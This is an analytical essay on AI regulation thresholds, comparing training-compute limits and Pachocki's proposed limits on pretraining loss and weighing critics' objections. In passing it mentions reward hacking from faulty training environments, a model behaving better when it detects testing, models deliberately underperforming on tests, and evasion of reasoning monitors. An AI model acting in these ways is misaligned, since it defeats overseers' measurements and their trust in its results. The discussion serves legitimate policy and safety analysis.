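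Heim and Koessler expected improvements after pretraining to be limited. They cited estimates that these improvements are equivalent to using 5 to 20 times the training compute, and suggested that regulators could allow a margin of about tenfold. They also recommended counting only pretraining compute, partly because fine-tuning usually added about 1%. Reinforcement learning has since become a much larger part of training, so both the margin and the 1% look out of date. The EU's approach, which counts all compute, including that used for synthetic data and fine-tuning, suits current training better.

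Hooker's criticism is strongest against anyone who treats compute as a measure of danger. If a compute threshold is only a first filter, letting dangerous models through matters more than false alarms, since a false alarm leads only to some testing and paperwork. Training on video mostly produces false alarms, as with the second model in the example. Better algorithms and longer reasoning are more serious problems because they let dangerous models stay under the threshold. McCandlish's figures show that a threshold of 10^26 probably misses several models near the frontier, which is a good reason to lower it. The figures are weaker evidence against having a threshold at all, because even Anthropic's efficient models took far more compute than almost any ordinary project.

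The threshold could also move automatically with the frontier. Heim and Koessler mention setting it at a tenth of the compute used in the largest known training run. This would keep small developers below the threshold as compute gets cheaper, but the threshold could also rise above the compute used to train models that are already dangerous. The EU and the 2023 US executive order instead set fixed numbers and directed officials to update them.

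### Rules aimed at a use

Some harms can come from models trained with so little compute that no workable threshold would cover them. The largest Stable Diffusion 3 model took about 5 × 10^22 FLOP to train, half of the EU's lower threshold and 1/200 of the higher one, yet it made pictures that people found attractive and often realistic. A threshold low enough to include it would also cover many harmless language models.

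The EU has therefore banned the use of AI to make sexual images of people without their consent. An amendment to the AI Act prohibits "nudification" apps, which turn ordinary photographs of people into fake nudes, and AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material. The ban has applied since 2 December 2026, regardless of a model's training compute, loss or other capabilities. Heim and Koessler argue more generally that compute thresholds rarely make sense for rules about how people use AI, and that most rules in a complete legal framework should not use them.

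The ban also applies to people who have no duties under the rules for general-purpose models. Under the Commission's guidelines, someone who modifies such a model takes on a provider's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. For a model trained with 10^23 FLOP, the threshold is about 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP. Training an open image model to undress people in images takes a tiny fraction of that, so it would not make someone a provider, but offering the result as an app is illegal.

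A ban on a particular use is much easier to enforce against an app or a website than against a person running an open model at home. It also works only for harms that lawmakers can describe in advance. Breaking into computer networks is already a crime, and banning it again would not help a regulator find out which new models can do it unaided. To find that out, someone has to choose which models to test before release, and training compute is still one of the few things an outsider can check by then.

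## Limits set in pretraining loss

On 22 November 2026, Pachocki proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how low a model's pretraining loss may go. Better algorithms let a developer train a stronger model while staying under a compute threshold, but they would not help it stay within a loss limit, because they also lower the loss. Most of the debate since the proposal has concerned text and code. A loss limit is much harder to define for models that also learn from images and video.

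### What Pachocki proposes

Pachocki wants developers to adopt "common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements". They would promise not to cross a limit until their ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour reached a concrete milestone. His example is a successor to chain-of-thought monitors, which check a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour. After reaching the milestone, the industry would set the next limit. Stanciuc (2026) points out in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* that Pachocki does not say where the first limit should be or when it should start.

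He expects new "transformative capabilities" at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70 nats per token on OpenAI's test code, a perplexity of about 2. OpenAI's best internal model was at 0.732 in November. At the rate Cotra and Denain estimated for the period since February 2026, OpenAI would reach 0.70 in about two and a half months and 0.68 in four. At the earlier rate, it would take about a year and a half to reach 0.70.

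Pachocki bases this expectation on what happened at higher losses. *OpenAI 公开大模型 “困惑度” 内部数据，呼吁以该指标建立 AI 行业安全发展红线* (杨, 2026) lists the levels he gives: fluent conversation at about 0.99, effective step-by-step reasoning at 0.91, and major advances in cybersecurity and mathematics below 0.8. At about 0.76, models began to solve problems that OpenAI's researchers had thought about for years. *OpenAI又想叫暂停* (苏, 2026) reports that nobody had trained the models specifically for those problems. But Pachocki matched abilities to losses after the fact, on one company's curve, and he says he doesn't know which abilities will come next. The levels are therefore a reason for caution around 0.70, but they don't predict any particular danger there.

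According to 机器之心's summary, he also chose loss because a single number covers a wide range of abilities, saturates more slowly than ordinary benchmarks, and may signal abilities that nobody is testing for. Developers can also measure it before reinforcement learning starts, which is when some of the risk may arise.

The proposal's timing reflects a worry about automated research. Reuters' *OpenAI scientist proposes industry AI limits tied to model intelligence metric* (2026) reports Pachocki's warning that AI could help produce fundamental advances in training methods as soon as 2027, after which capabilities could improve faster than monitoring. According to 苏, Pachocki attributes this year's faster fall in loss mainly to long-term research and computing power, and only slightly to automation.

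Loss also bears directly on monitoring. OpenAI found that models can do more tasks without written reasoning as their loss falls. A monitor that reads this reasoning becomes less useful when the model needs less of it. Among the arguments for the proposal, this seems the best reason to tie a limit on loss to a milestone in monitoring.

Zach Stein-Perlman, commenting on Davidmanheim's post, doubts that anyone will soon find strong evidence that it is safe to resume. If no one does, companies that reached the first limit would have to either stop for a long time or agree on a weaker milestone.

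### The difficulties he acknowledges

Pachocki says one of four difficulties with his own proposal is that losses are hard to compare between companies. Anthropic's figures, for example, come from different code and a different tokenizer, so a limit of 0.70 applied to the figures that companies publish now would have ruled out even Claude 1 from 2023.

Davidmanheim's objection about tokenizers applies here. One company's tokens might average 4 bytes of code and another's 3. If both companies had to stop at a limit of 0.70 nats per token, the second company's models would need a third more bits than the first company's to encode the same code.

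Three people replied that this was not a specific proposal and that adjusting for tokenizers would not be hard. They are right that converting to bits per byte removes most of the problem. Davidmanheim also objects to the procedure, because in a good-faith effort to reach a common rule, other companies shouldn't have to explain why the rule must be changed to be fair.

The gap between loss and performance on practical tests is harder to fix. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) shows that perplexity does not always favour the more accurate model, because it favours a more confident model only if accuracy also rises enough. Suppose two models answer questions with two options each. Model A is right 90% of the time and always gives its choice a probability of 0.90, so its loss is 0.325 nats. Model B is right 92% of the time but always gives its choice a probability of 0.99,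 so its loss is 0.378 nats. A limit set between the two losses would stop model A and allow model B, even though B is more accurate.

The unknown floor makes it hard to decide how far apart successive limits should be. 杨 reports Pachocki's concern that a tiny drop in loss near the floor could bring a large gain in intelligence. If the floor for OpenAI's test code is 0.60 nats, going from 0.732 to 0.70 removes 24% of the reducible loss. If the floor is 0.40, the same drop removes only 10%. Pachocki suggests setting one limit at a time, which is sensible because developers can learn from each step before choosing the next.

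Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, are less worried about these three difficulties. They write for the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress and wants to slow it down. They think a reasonable third party could fairly easily build a shared dataset for all the companies. They also think the unknown floor and the distance from practical tests matter only for deciding when to slow down, which they believe companies should do now. That answer won't satisfy a company that accepts limits in principle but wants evidence that a particular limit is necessary.

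Pachocki's remaining difficulty is that models also improve outside pretraining. This is the one that his critics take most seriously.

### Progress after pretraining

Kaplan, replying for Anthropic on 4 December, calls loss an excellent research tool, useful for example in forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining. 机器之心 reports that he also considers loss a much better guide to ability than total training compute. He thinks a developer could soon stay at the frontier without using more than 10^26 FLOP in any training run, even if it did not limit the pace of its own research.

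Staff at METR also see advantages in using perplexity over compute. Mowshowitz quotes Ajeya Cotra, who calls perplexity a natural metric to track and to build limits around. A colleague who posts as Tenobrus, speaking personally, considers it an improvement on compute alone but is unsure it is exactly the right metric for setting the pace.

Kaplan first objects that a loss limit doesn't account for reinforcement learning. A limit of 0.89 on OpenAI's curve would have blocked GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, even though o3 scored 12 points higher on Anthropic's capability index. Ivanov estimates that open-weight models would keep progressing at about half their usual speed if base models stopped improving, but he is unsure whether this would hold under an actual limit. Companies would probably put more money and effort into post-training, so progress could be faster than he estimates.

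Larsen and colleagues think it plausible that today's base models are already good enough for post-training alone to produce a superhuman AI researcher, which could then help build even more capable systems despite the limit. If they are right, a loss limit would not prevent what Pachocki wants to prevent. But reinforcement learning has nothing to reward on problems that a base model never solves, so a limit should slow progress on the hardest problems by more than the average. For anyone who wants progress to slow down, halving its rate is better than doing nothing, as Ivanov says.

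Kaplan also fears that a limit would make models less safe. If companies couldn't improve pretraining, they would apply much more reinforcement learning to smaller, cheaper base models. Anthropic trains models in thousands of simulated tasks, called environments. An error in an environment's rewards can teach a model to pursue a high score instead of doing what people want. Anthropic has evidence that faulty environments contributed to some recent incidents, as 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应* (2026) reports.

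Kaplan published the results of automated audits for misaligned behaviour as evidence that stronger base models are easier to align. The audits covered four models that went through post-training at about the same time, and lower scores are better.

| Model, from the smallest base model to the largest | Misaligned behaviour |
|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 3.19 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 3.10 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 2.79 |
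| Claude Fable 5.2 | 2.67 |

Kaplan calls this evidence preliminary, partly because Fable 5.2 showed the most awareness of being tested and may have behaved better for that reason. The comparison also varies the base model, while Kaplan worries about increasing reinforcement learning. A better test would be to take one small base model, train it with increasing amounts of reinforcement learning until it matched a larger model's ability, and then audit both.

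Stronger pretraining also carries safety risks. According to 机器之心, Kaplan accepts OpenAI's finding about tasks done without written reasoning, and notes that Claude Mythos 5.1 was better than earlier models at controlling its written reasoning on request. But he argues that the models used as monitors can improve too, and concludes that limiting only pretraining would be the greater risk. He may well be right, but his objection applies to a limit based solely on loss. Pachocki's wording, "perplexity and other measurements", could also cover limits on what models can do after reinforcement learning.

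### Making the loss look worse

A company subject to a loss limit would have a reason to inflate its models' losses. Larsen and colleagues give the example of a model that never writes the letter Z. It would have an infinite loss on any text containing that letter, but could still be extremely capable.

A less drastic version would be enough. Suppose one token in 200 contains a Z, and a developer cuts the model's probability for each of those tokens to a millionth of its original value. The average loss rises by ln(10^6)/200, or 0.07 nats per token. That would raise the loss of OpenAI's internal model from 0.732 to 0.80, well above the 0.761 of the released GPT-6.2 Astra. A developer could also raise the loss by making every prediction overconfident, like those of Model B above, without changing which token gets the highest probability.

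An auditor could detect both tricks by looking at which tokens had a high loss and whether the model's confidence matched its accuracy. Kaplan's examples, as 机器之心 reports them, are harder to police because a company might have legitimate reasons for them:

- Developers usually reduce the size of the training steps towards the end of pretraining, which lowers the loss. They could change how they do this and make up the difference later.
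- They could add another training objective, or use text diffusion, for which researchers often have only a bound on the loss.
- They could let the format of the test text differ from that of the training data, so the model predicts it badly for superficial reasons.
- They could put ordinary next-token prediction into the reinforcement learning stage, after the official measurement.

Kaplan argues that developers would lose little by doing any of this, because customers don't pay for a low pretraining loss. To make a model look worse on a capability index, developers would have to sell a worse product or lie about the results, and auditors could more easily catch a lie. This difference is a good reason not to rely on loss alone. It is less clear that an index is safe to rely on, because a model can also recognise a test and deliberately score badly.

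The critics disagree about how serious the problem is. Stein-Perlman thinks a company could surely raise perplexity easily while barely harming the abilities it cares about. Davidmanheim agrees that deliberate sabotage would be simple, but thinks most other plausible metrics are easier to game than a base model's loss. Larsen and colleagues want technical auditors to read the training code and data, and perhaps to train the model a little further to bring out abilities a company has hidden.

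It may be better to apply the limit to the lowest loss that an auditor can reach with a small, fixed amount of that extra training, on text like the test text. Suppressed letters, overconfidence and unfamiliar formats would then make little difference. Larsen and colleagues warn that some choices of training data might raise the loss in ways that are hard to undo, so this would not catch everything. The auditor would also need access to the model's parameters or to a copy that the company trained under supervision.

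### Progress that companies store up

A company that stopped at a loss limit could keep looking for better training methods without using them in a large model. Larsen and colleagues call the result an overhang. If research continued at the recent rate for a year while companies held their models at a loss of 0.70, one could reach about 0.54 in a single training run once the limit ended. Someone could also steal the unused methods and use them elsewhere.

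Larsen and colleagues still think a limit would be good, though "less good than other pacing proposals". They say an overhang does net harm only if the later burst of progress outweighs the time gained, and that companies could lift the limit gradually. They would support the proposal much more strongly if it also restricted research on pretraining algorithms. Stein-Perlman prefers caps on compute or delays before deployment, and considers limiting the creation of capable models a fundamentally bad way to control the pace.

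Limits on research would be much harder to verify than limits on a model's loss. A small experiment can reveal a better training method and looks like many other experiments, whereas a frontier training run occupies a large computing cluster for weeks. A loss limit may be worth having as a first agreement even if it leaves open the problem of restricting research.

### Whether a code limit would bind a multimodal model

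The proposal relies on loss curves from code, so any limit taken from them would be a limit on how well a model predicts code.

A model could improve greatly by training on video without reaching such a limit. Wu and colleagues' image-trained models, for example, did better on some spatial problems with almost the same text loss. A company could similarly develop better robot control or more convincing video without lowering its model's code loss. Models that generate only images or DNA sequences have no code loss to limit.

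This gap may be acceptable at first. Pachocki is mainly worried about AI that speeds up AI research and becomes harder to monitor, and those abilities depend heavily on text and code. But the boundary between modalities would be a weak point. Suppose a company trained a model on millions of hours of screen recordings of programmers at work. The model might learn to program by looking at a screen and moving a cursor, yet predict source files badly because it had rarely seen code as text tokens. The auditor's short extra training on text would probably reveal much of this knowledge, but without that step the limit would miss the model's programming ability.

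A limit on code loss could also stop a specialised code-completion model while allowing a more capable general one, because the specialised model might reach a lower loss if its training files were very similar to the test set. Ivanov found that losses on web text, code and other material were closely correlated across open-weight models, so this may not matter much today. But the developers of those models had no limit to avoid. Under a limit on code loss, a company could train its base model on less code and teach more programming through reinforcement learning, which would weaken the correlation.

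### Whether a combined loss would hide progress in text

Including images and video in a single average loss would extend the limit to more kinds of data but make it less reliable. Suppose a shared test set has one code token for every nine video tokens, and the companies agree that no model may have an average loss below 1.10 nats per token. The losses in the table are hypothetical.

| Model | Loss on code | Loss on video | Average | Within the limit |
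|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0.75 | 1.20 | 1.155 | Yes |
| Better at code | 0.68 | 1.21 | 1.157 | Yes |
| Better at video | 0.75 | 1.10 | 1.065 | No |

The model that improved at code passes through the range that worries Pachocki, but the limit does not stop it, because it became a little worse at video and its average loss rose slightly. The limit does stop the other model, which improved only at video, perhaps by predicting textures more accurately. Changing the proportions would not solve the problem, because changing the resolution or frame rate would alter the number of video tokens again.

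A weighted total of text loss and squared image error has the same fault. Tong and colleagues gave the image error a weight of 3, so a rise of 0.017 in that error would cancel a fall of 0.05 nats per token in text loss. Developers choose these weights to make training work well, so a regulator has no reason to assume they are the right weights for measuring risk.

Companies could report a separate loss for each type of data and stop when any loss crossed its limit. This works for prose and code but not yet for images, because companies' encoders differ and so their visual losses have no common unit. A company could track its own visual loss as long as it kept the same encoder, but that loss would be meaningless as a limit for competitors with different encoders.

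One way around this is to have every model predict the same text about the same images or video clips. Each company could use its own encoder, and an auditor would measure the loss on the text in bits per byte. The auditor would then blank out the images or clips and measure the loss again. The difference between the two losses would show how much the visual input helps the model predict the text. In Wu and colleagues' experiment with blank images, this difference grew with compute, so it can track progress in vision.

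The method can also test predictions about the physical world. In the earlier example of a ball rolling towards the edge of a table, the benefit of knowing what happens next was hard to see in the loss because it was spread over thousands of video tokens. If the model instead had to predict whether the next word is "falls" or "stops", the whole benefit would show up in the loss on that one word. The method provides little information about how realistic the pictures a model generates look, so a regulator concerned with fakes would still need to test the pictures.

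### What a workable measure needs

Several parts of a workable measure already have supporters. Other parts follow from the differences between modalities, and no one appears to have called for them in a published reply to Pachocki.

| Requirement | Problem it addresses | Who supports it |
|---|---|---|
| Shared held-out data | Companies test on different code | Larsen and colleagues |
| Loss in bits per byte | Companies use different tokenizers | Davidmanheim raised the problem; Ivanov corrected for it |
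| Auditors who can train the model further | Companies can make the loss look worse | Larsen and colleagues |
| Tests after post-training | Loss leaves out reinforcement learning | Kaplan |
| Separate limits for prose, code and text about images | An average can hide progress | Follows from the examples above |
| The same text with real and blank images | Visual losses have no common unit | Follows from the examples above |

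The shared data would have to be newer than every model's training data, as in Ivanov's study, and include plenty of code and prose written by people rather than by the companies' own models. A third party would have to keep the data private and replace them regularly. After each replacement, the auditor would have to remeasure some older models on the new data, so that a limit set on the old data could be converted.

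For the tests after post-training, Kaplan suggests combining a general capability index with tests of whether a model can evade monitoring and measures of how much AI speeds up AI research. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic had already proposed tracking how much of its research AI performs, how well people oversee its AI agents, and how it divides its compute. These measures are closer than any loss to the danger Pachocki describes. But a company can calculate most of them only after it has a working model, so loss would still be useful as an earlier warning.

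A capability index, like the loss, needs to be separated by domain. It places each model on one scale, so a large gain in vision and a small one in programming can produce the same score as the reverse. Visual, coding and monitoring tests should therefore have separate limits, and a regulator should be able to see each score.

Someone also has to decide when a company has crossed a limit, and Larsen and colleagues note that Pachocki does not say who. OpenAI and Anthropic have both committed to embedded evaluators, outsiders with access similar to an employee's. Kaplan wants these evaluators to test internal models before release, because those models are the most likely to speed up AI research. He also supports a proposal by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that a company wait some days after training a new frontier model before using it for research on AI capabilities. The evaluators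 could use that time to run tests that pretraining loss cannot replace.
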